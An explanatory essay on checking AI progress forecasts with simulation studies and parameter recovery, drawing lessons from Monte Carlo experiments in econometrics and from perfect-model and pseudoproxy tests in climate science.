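# Testing AI forecasting methods on simulated histories with known answers

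## What a test on simulated data is and why AI forecasting needs one

A test on simulated data checks a statistical method by running it on invented data for which the tester already knows the right answer. Statisticians call this a simulation study and use it routinely. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) reviewed one 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found at least one such study in 199 of its 264 research articles.

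AI forecasters test their methods this way much less often. They estimate how fast AI systems are improving, or when a system will match people at most kinds of paid work, and governments and investors act on these estimates. Yet in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody has independently stress-tested the field's influential models.

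### The procedure

The tester first chooses a data-generating process, which is a rule for producing the data, including its parameters and noise. For AI, the rule might be that the best model's true score rises by a fixed amount each year and that every measured score differs from the true one by a random error. A computer draws the errors and produces, say, six years of scores. The tester then hides everything after year three. The remaining scores form a synthetic history, which should contain only what a forecaster at that date would have had. One common pitfall that Morris and colleagues list is failing to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. For instance, a forecaster does not know the true size of the noise, so a fair test does not supply it.

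Next the tester runs the estimator, the procedure under test, on the synthetic history to get a parameter estimate or a forecast, usually with an interval around it. The tester then compares this result with the truth. Checking whether an estimator returns the values used in the simulation is called parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, treat it as a required step before interpreting any fitted parameter. They write that poor recovery suggests either too little data for the model or a bug in the code, and that in their experience a bug is fairly likely.

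A single synthetic history proves little, because the noise may happen to be kind. So the tester repeats the exercise with fresh noise, commonly 500 or 1,000 times, which makes it a Monte Carlo experiment, and reports how the estimates behave as a group:

- Bias is the average of the estimates minus the true value.
- Spread, or the empirical standard error, is the standard deviation of the estimates from one synthetic history to the next.
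- Coverage is the share of synthetic histories in which the stated interval contains the truth. A 95% interval should manage 95%.

Bias, spread and coverage should be considered together. A method that always estimated 0.5 units a year, whatever the data, would have no spread but would be useless. Coverage can fall short because the intervals are too narrow or because they are centered on the wrong value. In the second case, more data can make coverage worse if the intervals shrink while the bias stays the same.

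The scores are uncertain because they come from a finite number of synthetic histories. A coverage of p measured on n histories has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% coverage, this is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 histories and 2.2 points with 100, so a measured 92% from 100 histories is weak evidence against a method. Of the 100 articles that Morris and colleagues examined closely, 93 did not mention this error.

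### The methods to test

Compute-based forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The forecaster estimates how much training compute a system with the desired ability would need, then projects when some developer could afford it. The projection combines trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress (the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is the best-known example. Estimates of the compute needed span many orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to them can move the forecast date by decades.

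Scaling-law extrapolation predicts something narrower, a model's loss, which is the error that training reduces. A scaling law is a formula relating loss to the model's size, its data or its training compute. Researchers fit the formula to a series of models they can afford to train, then use it to predict the loss of a model that is still too expensive to train. The fitted curves have held up well over several orders of magnitude of compute, but it is much less clear how a given loss translates into general ability.

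Trend and benchmark models can omit the inputs and fit measured performance against release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale and finds the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It then extends the line three years ahead and labels the result a naive forecast. The evaluation group METR instead measures performance by time horizon, the time humans take to complete tasks that an AI system solves with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) finds that this horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025.

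### Why real history is not enough

The natural check on any of these is a backtest, in which the forecaster makes a forecast from an earlier date in real history and compares it with what followed. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups, fitted each method on the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after. The best method used release date to predict a general ability factor, then used that factor to predict benchmark scores. Its typical error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that used Chatbot Arena ratings as the intermediate step had an error of 0.095; these ratings come from users voting between pairs of answers. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave an error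 of 0.119.

The backtest can't reliably show whether a method with an error of 0.082 is better than one with an error of 0.095. It scored only the few models at the frontier, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that this makes the errors noisy. A tester can't rerun real history with the same laboratories releasing slightly different models, but can produce a thousand such runs with synthetic histories and count how often the worse method wins by luck.

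METR's data show how much a forecast can depend on a handful of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period, 172 days for models from 2023 to 2025 on a narrower set of tasks, and about three months for 2024 models alone. Over three years, those rates would multiply the time horizon by roughly 40, 80 and 4,000. The paper describes extrapolation from the short record as not robust.

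Compute-based methods are harder to backtest because developers have largely stopped publishing training compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled public records for a selected, incomplete sample of 62 systems. Training-compute estimates exist for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven have both, so a backtest of a link between the two would have only seven data points. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lack a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon.

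The date people most want forecast is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. No arrival date has been observed, so forecasts of it can't be scored. Forecasters can build up a record on short questions with clear answers, but Sarma and colleagues see no guarantee that accuracy on those questions carries over to forecasts of transformative AI. In a synthetic history, the tester chooses the arrival date, so a forecast can be scored against it.

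Backtests are still needed because they use real-world data, which can contain oddities that a simulation's designers did not think to include.

### Simulations that test nothing

Many AI timelines models already run thousands of Monte Carlo simulations, which can be confused with a test on simulated data. A model of whole brain emulation, described in a review by the research group Epoch AI, is typical. Its author put probability distributions on the dates at which four requirements would be met: enough hardware, a project with the funds to buy it, good enough brain scanning, and good enough neuroscience. The program draws a date for each and takes the latest as the arrival date. Thousands of draws give a spread of arrival dates with a median of 2064.

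This is a Monte Carlo forecast. It is useful for working out what the author's assumptions imply, but it doesn't compare anything with a known truth. Using ten million draws instead of ten thousand would make the resulting distribution smoother, but it would still reflect the same opinions. The simulations behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, are also of this kind. A backtest can show that a method performs badly, but only on one real history. A recovery test can show this on as many simulated histories as the tester generates.

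A Monte Carlo forecast can itself be tested on simulated histories. The tester treats the whole model as the estimator, sets its inputs using only the visible part of each history, and checks whether the hidden arrival date falls within the model's forecast ranges as often as their stated probabilities imply.

### Identifiability, misspecification and the inverse crime

A sound method can still fail a recovery test if the model's parameters are not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values would produce indistinguishable data. *Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection* calls a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the noisy data that researchers can actually collect would be enough. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering* stresses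 that a model cannot be practically identifiable unless it is structurally identifiable.

*The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) gives a structural example in which a researcher tries to find the position of a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. At a single frequency, mirrors half a wavelength apart return exactly the same signal, so even a perfectly precise measurement at that frequency can't distinguish them, but adding a measurement at a second frequency can.

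Wilson and Collins give an example of the practical kind. They simulated players choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines, where one parameter set how strictly a player favoured the machine that seemed better. The fit recovered that parameter well between about 1 and 10 and badly outside it, because players with very high values behave almost alike. They also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated. If the tester drew the true values independently but the estimates are correlated, the fit is offsetting errors in one parameter with errors in another. AI forecasting is prone to this when two causes of progress have grown together, as training compute and algorithmic progress have.

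Misspecification is a mismatch between the form of the fitted model and the process that made the data. It is the more dangerous problem because the output can look fine. Wirgin fits a straight-line model to data from a quadratic one and gets a single, definite answer. That answer is wrong, and its relative error grows with the curvature the line leaves out.

A recovery test can miss this completely if the tester simulates data from the same model that the method fits. The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress named this practice the "inverse crime" in a textbook on reconstructing objects from the waves they scatter. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the body's interior from electrical measurements at the skin, describes using the same model as a natural first test, then calls for data from an independent model.

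Wirgin argues that the "inverse crime", simulating and fitting data with the same equation, can be useful. The mirror example supports him, because using the same equation for both is what exposes the false positions. His point seems right, within limits. An estimator that cannot recover parameters from its own model's data is unlikely to work on real data, so the test is worth running first. But passing it does not show that the estimator will work on real data. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, since the process behind real behaviour is almost certainly more complicated than the fitted model. The same is true of the process behind AI progress.

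### A worked example

The simplest recovery test can be done without a computer. In this example, the slope comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and everything else is made up. Suppose the true frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. A forecaster sees 12 quarterly scores, each off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The forecaster fits a straight line to the scores by least squares and extends it to three years past the last one.

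The precision of the slope depends on how widely the dates spread. The squared distances of the 12 dates from their midpoint add up to 8.94 (in years squared), and the standard error of the slope is

0.15 / √8.94 ≈ 0.050 units a year.

The forecast date lies 4.375 years from the midpoint of the data. The standard error of the fitted line there is

0.15 × √(1/12 + 4.375²/8.94) ≈ 0.22 units.

Over many synthetic histories, the bias would be zero and about 95% of the estimated slopes would fall between 0.45 and 0.65. If the forecaster knew the size of the noise, intervals of ±0.44 units around the forecast would have 95% coverage. At 0.55 units a year, that is about ten months either way, which is respectable for a forecast from three years of data. Nearly all of the forecast's error comes from the estimated slope. Doubling the record to 24 quarters would cut the slope's standard error by a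 factor of almost three, to 0.018.

It looks this good because the example grants the forecaster independent noise, the correct curve and no break in the trend.

The measurements' errors may well be correlated, because 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements in Costa's audit came from one METR programme and shared tasks and fitting choices. If each quarter's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous quarter's, and the correlation halves with each further quarter, the slope's real standard error rises from 0.050 to 0.072. A forecaster who still assumes the errors are independent will publish 95% intervals that contain the true slope about 83% of the time.

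Fitting the wrong type of curve makes a forecast far worse. Suppose the true yearly gain grows by 0.1 units every year and is 0.55 at the midpoint of the data. Over the three years of data, this path stays within 0.06 units of the best straight line, a difference that noise of 0.15 easily hides. Three years after the data end, the line is 0.92 units too low on average, which is four times its standard error, and the ±0.44 interval contains the true value in fewer than 2% of synthetic histories.

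The trend may also break. If the yearly gain doubles to 1.10 half a year before the data end, only the last two points reflect the change. The fitted slope rises to 0.61 on average, just over one standard error above the old value, and the forecast falls 1.6 units short, which is about three years of progress at the old pace.

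## Monte Carlo experiments in econometrics

Economists, like AI forecasters, have only one history to work with, and many of the quantities they measure rise together. They began testing their models and methods on artificial economies in the 1950s, and several of the mistakes they found are easy to repeat with AI data.

### Artificial business cycles

The Klein-Goldberger model was a set of equations describing the American economy. In *The Dynamic Properties of the Klein-Goldberger Model*, Adelman and Adelman (1959) extrapolated the model's external inputs and solved its equations for a hundred simulated years on an IBM 650. The simulated economy showed no sign of oscillating. When they added random shocks of a plausible size, it went through business cycles comparable to real ones.

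The Adelmans were testing whether a data-generating process could produce a realistic history, not testing an estimator. A tester should know this about a process before trusting results from it. King and Plosser later repeated the test on a real business cycle model, which belongs to a rival school of economics. They checked whether established methods for measuring business cycles could distinguish the artificial series from the actual ones, and found that the cycles in the main economic aggregates matched fairly well.

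Two quite different accounts of the economy produced realistic cycles, so realistic cycles can't be strong evidence for either. The same will hold for synthetic histories of AI progress. A tester should discard a process whose output looks nothing like the historical record, but many different processes will produce output that resembles it.

### Spurious regression

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random shock. Many economic series behave roughly like this, because a shock to prices or output tends to persist. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long. They regressed one walk in each pair on the other and applied the usual test for a relationship at the 5% level, which should give a false alarm in about five of the 100 pairs. It gave one in about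 three quarters of them.

The test divides the estimated slope by its standard error and calls the result significant if the ratio is above about 2. For unrelated series, the size of this ratio should average 0.8. In the simulations it averaged 4.5, so the usual formula understated the standard error by a factor of 5.6. The ratio would have had to exceed 11.2 for the slope to be truly significant at the 5% level.

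The formula fails because it treats the 50 values as 50 separate pieces of evidence, when each is nearly the same as the one before it. A random walk also drifts away from its starting point for long stretches, so two unrelated walks will often rise together, or one will rise while the other falls. Either pattern appears in the regression as a relationship.

Adding more explanatory variables made false significance more common and improved the apparent fit. With one unrelated random walk as the explanatory variable, 76% of regressions were falsely significant and the average adjusted R² (the share of variation that the regression appears to explain, corrected for the number of variables) was 0.26. With five, the figures were 96% and 0.59.

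Granger and Newbold recommended regressing changes on changes. In their simulations, this reduced the false-alarm rate for random walks to between 2% and 10%. It worked less well when they added independent noise to each random walk, which made the series resemble benchmark scores measured with error. Regressions on the levels of these series were falsely significant 64% to 90% of the time, and regressions on the changes still gave about twice as many false alarms as they should have. Granger and Newbold suggested fitting models to both levels and changes and interpreting the two together, and did not claim that differencing solves every problem. They cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure for 1947 to 1962, which had a corrected R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

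In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, McCallum objects that no careful researcher would stop at such a regression. Its residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, are visibly correlated from one period to the next, which is a standard warning sign. A researcher who saw it would correct for the correlation and re-estimate, and in McCallum's simulations this brings false-alarm rates close to the correct level.

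The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests, since Granger and Newbold pointed to the same warning sign and complained that published papers ignored it. However, the correction requires enough data to see the pattern in the residuals. Fifty values are enough, but the seven AI systems for which Costa found both a compute estimate and a time horizon are too few. Training compute and benchmark scores have both risen over time, so a close fit between them, or between either one and the date, is weak evidence that one drives the other.

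### Searching for a known model

A forecaster with several possible predictors will usually try different combinations and keep the best one. Economists call this specification search, or data mining when they disapprove of it. Michael Lovell tested the practice in a 1983 experiment, which Hoover (2012) describes in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*. Lovell took 20 real macroeconomic series and built nine artificial models from subsets of them, with known coefficients and random errors. He then tried three simple search procedures, such as choosing the variables that gave the best fit. All three selected irrelevant variables far more often than their stated error rates implied.

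Hoover and Perez (1999), in *Data mining reconsidered*, ran a similar experiment with a more elaborate search, using 1,000 simulated data sets for each of nine models. Becker, Paruolo and Saltelli, in *Exploring Hoover and Perez's experimental designs using global sensitivity analysis*, describe the design in detail and rerun the original code. Every run uses the same 18 real American series, covering 139 quarters, as explanatory variables. Only the dependent variable is simulated. Hoover and Perez chose the coefficients used to generate it to resemble those from a regression for American consumer spending.

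The search starts with 40 candidate variables: the 18 series, their values one quarter earlier, and four past values of the artificial variable. These allow about 1.1 trillion possible models. The algorithm follows up to ten paths, deleting weak variables one at a time and undoing any deletion that makes the model fail a set of statistical checks. It then selects the path whose final model fits best. A run counts as a success only if the selected model contains every true variable and no others.

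When none of the 40 candidate variables mattered, the algorithm correctly selected none of them in 79% of runs at the 1% significance level, 30% at the 5% level, and only 7% at the 10% level. With that many candidates, even a modest error rate per variable makes at least one false selection likely.

Success also depended on how strong the true effects were. One model used the money supply and government purchases, with a coefficient of −0.023 on the purchases. The algorithm found exactly these two variables in 0.4% of runs. In two variants with the same noise but coefficients of −0.32 and −0.65, the success rate rose to 71% and 81%. The near-total failure in the original model is therefore weak evidence against the search, because the effect of government purchases was too small to detect in 139 quarters of data.

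Hoover separates these two sources of failure. The "cost of inference" is the uncertainty that remains even if the researcher knows which variables belong in the model, and the "cost of search" is the uncertainty added by having to search for them. A fair score therefore compares the algorithm with a researcher who already knows the right variables and only has to estimate the coefficients. Evaluators should make the same comparison before attributing an AI forecasting method's failure on a short record to the method itself.

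The original code recovered two of the models in only 1% and 24% of runs at the 1% level, and Becker and colleagues traced this to a coding error in the noise. Each shock was supposed to fade gradually, but the program made it last into the next quarter and then vanish, so the data didn't come from the model the algorithm was supposed to find. With the noise corrected, the success rates rose to 77% and 76%. Testers should therefore check the simulator for bugs as well as the fitting code. The case also shows how far an exact-recovery score can fall when the true process isn't among the candidates.

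Economists disagreed about what the experiment proved. In *Discussion of 'Data Mining Reconsidered'*, Hansen (1999) argued that simple information criteria, which score a model by its fit minus a penalty for each extra variable, work at least as well as the elaborate search. Hendry and Krolzig (1999) reported improvements to the algorithm on the same designs. Becker and colleagues found that just tightening the significance level to 0.04% raised the algorithm's average success rate to about 94%, not counting variables too weak to detect.

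That last figure overstates how well the algorithm would do in practice, because Becker and colleagues chose the significance level that recovered the known truth most often. A researcher with real data can't do that, and the algorithm's performance fell quickly on either side of the best setting. Becker and colleagues compare the whole family of designs to a single planet in a galaxy. If researchers keep improving their methods on the same few artificial worlds, some of the improvement will be specific to those worlds.

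Holding back the most recent data during the search is a practical safeguard against models that fit well only because of the search. In simulations modelled on Lovell's and on Hoover and Perez's, Clark used the held-back data to compare the selected model's forecasts with those from a simpler benchmark. Most of the tests had roughly the right false-alarm rate, so they could catch such models.

### Parameters the data cannot pin down

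Hoover describes a textbook example from economics of parameters that are not identifiable. Suppose the demand for electricity depends on its price and the temperature, while the supply depends on its price and the price of coal. An observer sees only the price and quantity at which supply and demand meet. If neither the temperature nor the price of coal changes, the data contain a single meeting point, and any number of demand curves pass through it. If the price of coal changes, the supply curve shifts and traces out the demand curve, so the observer can measure the demand curve's slope. To recover all the parameters, the temperature and the price of coal have to vary independently.

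A researcher can work out which parameters the data determine in a small model like this one, but doing so is much harder in a large model. *Back to square one* (Canova and Sala, 2006) examined dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are macroeconomic models built from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions. Economists often fit them by estimating from data how the economy responds to a shock, then choosing the parameters that bring the model's response closest to the estimated one.

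Canova and Sala found three kinds of failure to be widespread. Under observational equivalence, different models match the responses equally well. Under partial identification, the data determine only some combination of parameters, such as their product. Under weak identification, one set of values fits best, but very different values fit almost as well. These failures bias estimates and make significance tests unreliable, and they can lead a researcher to choose a false model.

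A fitting program will return a number for each parameter even if the data can't determine its value. A researcher can check for this problem before using real data by changing one parameter and seeing whether the model's predictions change. If they barely change, or if changing another parameter can undo the effect, a good fit to real data will not be evidence for the estimated values.

### When the simulation's own model is wrong

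Some economists have used simulations to choose a method as well as to find faults. In an empirical Monte Carlo study, the researcher builds a data-generating process from the real data set, runs several estimators on simulated copies, and adopts whichever does best. This approach is limited because the simulated data resemble the real data only in the ways that the fitted model allows.

Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, examined two versions of this procedure for choosing among estimators of treatment effects, such as the effect of a training programme on its participants' earnings. They applied both to a real case in which they already knew how well each estimator performed. The procedures were more useful for choosing an estimator with a low mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than for choosing one that did well on the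 paper's other measure of performance. But a simple bootstrap, which draws new samples from the real observations and so needs much less of a model, did at least as well on mean squared error and often better.

A small example with made-up data shows how a simulation can rank estimators in the wrong order. A forecaster has 12 quarterly scores and can extend them either by fitting a straight line by least squares and continuing it, or by starting from the latest score and adding the average quarterly change so far. The true process is either a fixed trend, where each score is a point on a straight line plus independent noise, or a random walk with drift, where each score is the previous score plus a constant and a random shock. The table gives the typical (root mean square) forecast error, in units of the standard deviation of one quarter's noise or shock.

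| True process | Forecast for | Fitted line | Latest score plus average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | Next quarter | 1.17 | 1.48 |
| Fixed trend | Three years ahead | 1.80 | 2.56 |
| Random walk with drift | Next quarter | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| Random walk with drift | Three years ahead | 5.39 | 5.01 |

Suppose the true process is a random walk, but the tester fits a line to the record and simulates from that line. The fitted line will be more accurate than the competing method in the simulations but less accurate on the real series at both forecast distances, and its real-series errors for the next quarter will be 45% larger.

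The best reply is to vary the data-generating process and run every estimator on every process, as the table does with two processes and two estimators. If one estimator performs best on every process, the tester can choose it without knowing which process is true. If the best estimator differs between processes, the results show what the choice depends on. Here it depends on whether shocks last, and the tester can look for evidence about that.

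Hoover describes a much larger grid that he and Perez built for research on why some countries grow faster than others. They started from 36 variables for 107 countries. They drew up 30 true models at each of four sizes, containing 0, 3, 7 or 14 of the variables, and simulated each model 100 times. On these 12,000 data sets they compared three ways of deciding which variables matter:

- Extreme-bounds analysis keeps a variable only if it stays significant in every combination with the others that the researcher tries. It almost never kept a false variable, but with many true variables it rejected nearly all of those too.
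- A relaxed version keeps a variable that is significant in at least 95% of the combinations. It kept far too many false variables, except when there were no true ones to find.
- The general-to-specific search, a later version of the one from 1999, kept false variables at or below the stated rate. It found true variables about as often as a researcher who knew the right model would have.

The faults of the first two methods appeared only when the models contained true variables, so a test with only the empty models would not have revealed them.

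Even this grid omits cases where the true model is not some combination of the 36 candidates. A grid also can't show which of its processes describes the real world. Testers need real data for that, and one study of technology costs used both simulated and real data.

### Technology costs as random walks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The list runs from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. Forecasters had usually fitted a fixed trend to the logarithm of the cost, y, with a yearly rate of change μ and independent noise e:

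y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, where n is that year's shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The equations for the fixed trend and the random walk look almost alike, and without noise the two models are identical. With noise, they imply very different futures. A bad year under the fixed trend has no effect on the next one, because the cost returns to the trend line, but under the random walk it raises every later cost.

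Their forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. If the shocks have standard deviation K, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the date being forecast, which would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated μ, which the forecast multiplies by τ.

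This formula lets Farmer and Lafond pool the technologies. If the model is right, dividing each forecast error by the technology's own estimated volatility should put the errors for all the technologies on one curve, even though transistors and beer, for example, differ greatly in how fast their costs fall and how much they fluctuate. Pooling 53 records gives much more evidence about the accuracy of long forecasts than the little available from a single record of 15 or 20 years.

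They tested this with hindcasts, which are backtests made from every possible starting date. Each forecast used six years of costs and extended up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts, but many overlapped and shared the same shocks, so there were far fewer independent tests. They couldn't calculate from the formula alone how large a mismatch to expect by chance.

They answered that by simulation. For each technology, they generated an artificial series with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one. They made the same hindcasts on the artificial series, calculated the average error, and repeated the whole process thousands of times. This gave the range of errors that 53 series of these lengths would produce if the model were true.

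The real errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simulations, well beyond what chance would explain. So Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year. With θ = 0.63, the simulated errors matched the real ones at nearly every distance up to 20 years. They also compared the whole distribution of errors with 10,000 simulated distributions. With θ = 0.63, 16% to 21% of the simulated distributions lay further from the theory than the real one did, compared with about 1% or less with θ = 0.25.

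They chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, so the match in size is not independent support for the model. The agreement across 20 different distances is stronger evidence, since they had only one number to adjust. But when they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was about 0.25, the value they could reject. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified, and they suspect that θ really differs between technologies.

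The selection of technologies may also have helped. Farmer and Lafond dropped those whose costs did not clearly fall, but they judged this from the full records, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out.

Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. Removing the carry-over by setting θ to zero in their formula would cut that chance to about 1%. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The standard deviation of the shocks rose by about 0.76 for each extra unit of yearly improvement in log cost. If AI is similar, a synthetic history with very fast progress and only small shocks would make forecasting look too easy.

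An ordinary trend line gives intervals that are too narrow for a random walk. The method estimates noise from the scatter of the data around the line, but least squares fits the line to the walk's random movements and so absorbs much of that movement into the slope. The standard formula then adds a single noise term for the future date, although a new shock will arrive every quarter and permanently shift the series.

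With the 12 quarterly scores from the table, the forecaster who fits a line would report a standard error of about 1.7 shocks for a forecast three years ahead. The real standard error is 5.4 shocks, about three times as large, so a stated 95% interval would contain the true value in only about half of synthetic histories. For the slope, the real standard error is about four times the reported one.

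More data would not fix this. With 24 quarters, the reported standard error of the slope falls by about half, but the real standard error falls by only 30%, leaving it nearly six times the reported one.

It is hard to tell from the record whether AI progress is closer to a fixed trend or a random walk. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two. They preferred the random walk partly because it forecast better, especially over short horizons, where the table also shows its largest advantage. Until AI records are long enough for the same comparison, a test of an AI trend forecast should include both processes.

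## Perfect-model tests in climate science

A climate model is a program that calculates how air, water and heat move around the planet. It combines physical equations with approximations, partly fitted to observations, for processes such as cloud formation that are too small to calculate directly. In a perfect-model test, a researcher treats one run of a climate model as if it were the real world. The researcher gives a statistical method only the data that observers in that world would have, then scores the method's answer against the rest of the run.

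"Perfect" refers to the pretence that the model is the real world, not to the model's quality. A model that warms too quickly can still be used, because the test checks whether the method recovers what happened in that model's world. The method is usually much simpler than the climate model and has a different form, so the test avoids the inverse crime.

### Forecasting the warming of a simulated world

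In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) tested how much another decade of data improves a forecast of warming by 2050. They treated the global temperature record from NorESM2-LM, a full-scale Norwegian climate model, as the truth. Their forecasting method was a far simpler climate model with two unknowns: climate sensitivity (the long-run warming that follows a doubling of CO2) and the strength of the cooling from aerosols (fine particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight).

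With the simulated record up to 2014, the method couldn't distinguish high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling from low sensitivity with weak cooling, because both fitted about equally well. Its forecasts for 2050 were spread over almost 1°C. Adding the simulated years 2015 to 2025 centred the forecast on the true response and cut its variance by 42% to 54%, depending on which of three runs supplied the data. This narrowed the forecast range by about a quarter to a third.

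Nearly all the new information came from the extra decade's average temperature. The slope within the decade added little, because natural variability dominates over so short a period. AI forecasters often rely on recent slopes, such as the three-month doubling time that METR found for 2024 models alone. A similar test could show whether the average of recent scores predicts better than the slope does.

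This result covers one global number from one climate model, and Watson-Parris and colleagues expect regional changes to be harder to constrain. Their benchmark also includes perfect-model tests for machine-learning climate models. A developer trains such a model on the historical part of a physics-based model's run and has it predict the rest.

### Reconstructing a known past

Thermometer records with wide coverage begin in the mid-nineteenth century. To estimate earlier temperatures, researchers use proxies, natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores that respond partly to temperature. In a step called calibration, they estimate how the proxies varied with temperature during the thermometer era. They then apply that relationship to earlier centuries.

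Nobody can check the result against real temperatures from the year 1400, but researchers can check the method in a simulated world. They call this a pseudoproxy experiment. Smerdon (2012), in *Climate models as a test bed for climate reconstruction methods*, reviews about a decade of these experiments and describes four steps:

1. Take a climate model's run covering many centuries, and keep only temperatures from the places and periods for which real thermometer and proxy records exist.
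2. Add random noise to the series that stand in for proxies, since a tree's growth also depends on things other than temperature.
3. Apply the reconstruction method to the simulated thermometer and proxy data.
4. Compare the reconstruction with the model's actual temperatures in the centuries before thermometers.

The choice of signal and noise in step 2 usually affects the results most. Researchers describe the amount of noise by a ratio s, the standard deviation of local temperature divided by that of the noise. The correlation between the pseudoproxy and local temperature is then

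s / √(1 + s²).

Researchers generally consider values of s between 0.25 and 0.5 realistic. For these values, the correlation is between 0.24 and 0.45, and noise makes up 80% to 94% of the variance.

Noise on this scale can make past temperature changes look too small. If noise makes up 75% of the variance of a single proxy, regressing temperature on the proxy gives a slope of 0.25, because on average only a quarter of a year's movement in the proxy reflects temperature. Over a century the noise averages out, so the proxy's average shows the full temperature change. The method still multiplies that change by 0.25, so a century that was 1°C colder appears only 0.25°C colder.

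In 2004, a team led by Hans von Storch reported this kind of loss in the method behind the "hockey stick", a temperature reconstruction that shows small changes for centuries followed by sharp recent warming. The team tested the method, which Mann, Bradley and Hughes had published in 1998, on a simulated millennium. When noise made up half the variance of the pseudoproxies, the reconstruction recovered only about 20% of the century-scale variability. The team suggested that real temperature swings might have been at least twice as large as such reconstructions showed. A US congressional inquiry cited the criticism.

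Wahl, Ritson and Ammann (2006), in *Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"*, pointed out that von Storch's team had tested a different method from the one Mann, Bradley and Hughes used, because the team had removed the long-term trend from the data before calibration. Removing the trend makes the loss worse because it discards much of the temperature signal and leaves the noise. In the single-proxy example, a trend that doubled the variance of temperature during calibration would raise the slope from 0.25 to 0.4.

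Wahl and colleagues estimated that, with the trend left in, the loss was at most about 0.2°C out of a total range of 1.3°C for pseudoproxies without noise. They also argued that the mistake should have been obvious, because the altered method reproduced the simulated temperatures poorly even in the thermometer era, when the original method had matched the real ones.

von Storch, Zorita and colleagues (2006), in *Response to Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"*, conceded that they had not tested the original method. They then did so, using two climate models and 100 random draws of noise that made up 75% of the pseudoproxies' variance. The loss was smaller but still considerable. In one of the climate models, every reconstruction understated the variability. In the other, the loss grew when part of each year's noise carried over into the next, which imitates slow changes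 in tree growth that have nothing to do with climate.

They also showed that the usual validation score would not reliably have revealed the mistake. A perfect match scores 1, and a score below 0 counts as a failure. In one climate model, the original method scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the altered one 0.26 to 0.61. In the other, the altered method did slightly better, scoring 0.57 to 0.76 against 0.52 to 0.74 for the original. The 1998 paper reported a score of 0.53 for the proxies that reach back to 1600.

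Wahl and colleagues were right that the first experiment implemented the method incorrectly and so exaggerated the loss. A bias still remains at realistic noise levels, as von Storch and colleagues argued. Anyone testing a published AI forecasting method can avoid the original mistake by running the original code, or by first checking that a rewritten version reproduces the published forecast from the real data.

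Other experiments gave mixed results. *Testing the fidelity of methods used in proxy-based reconstructions of past climate* (2005), which Mann, Wahl and Ammann co-wrote, found two widely used approaches reliable within their estimated uncertainties. Smerdon lists successes for several methods but also many experiments in which methods lost variability or gave the wrong average.

Two versions of the same algorithm differed only in how they stabilised the regression. In simulations, one reproduced the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere even with heavy noise, while the other lost variability and was biased. But when applied to real proxies, they gave very similar reconstructions. This suggests that the simulated data differed from the real data in some way that affected the algorithm, so the bias in the real reconstruction may not be the same size as in the simulations. Several of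 the studies also used incorrectly processed climate-model data and, like Hoover and Perez's experiment, needed corrections.

In one experiment with s at 0.5, the reconstruction matched the hemispheric average well, but its errors in some regions approached or exceeded 1°C. A method that recovers the trend in an overall index of AI ability could likewise be badly wrong about particular abilities, so testers should score those separately.

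### Estimating sensitivity from historical warming

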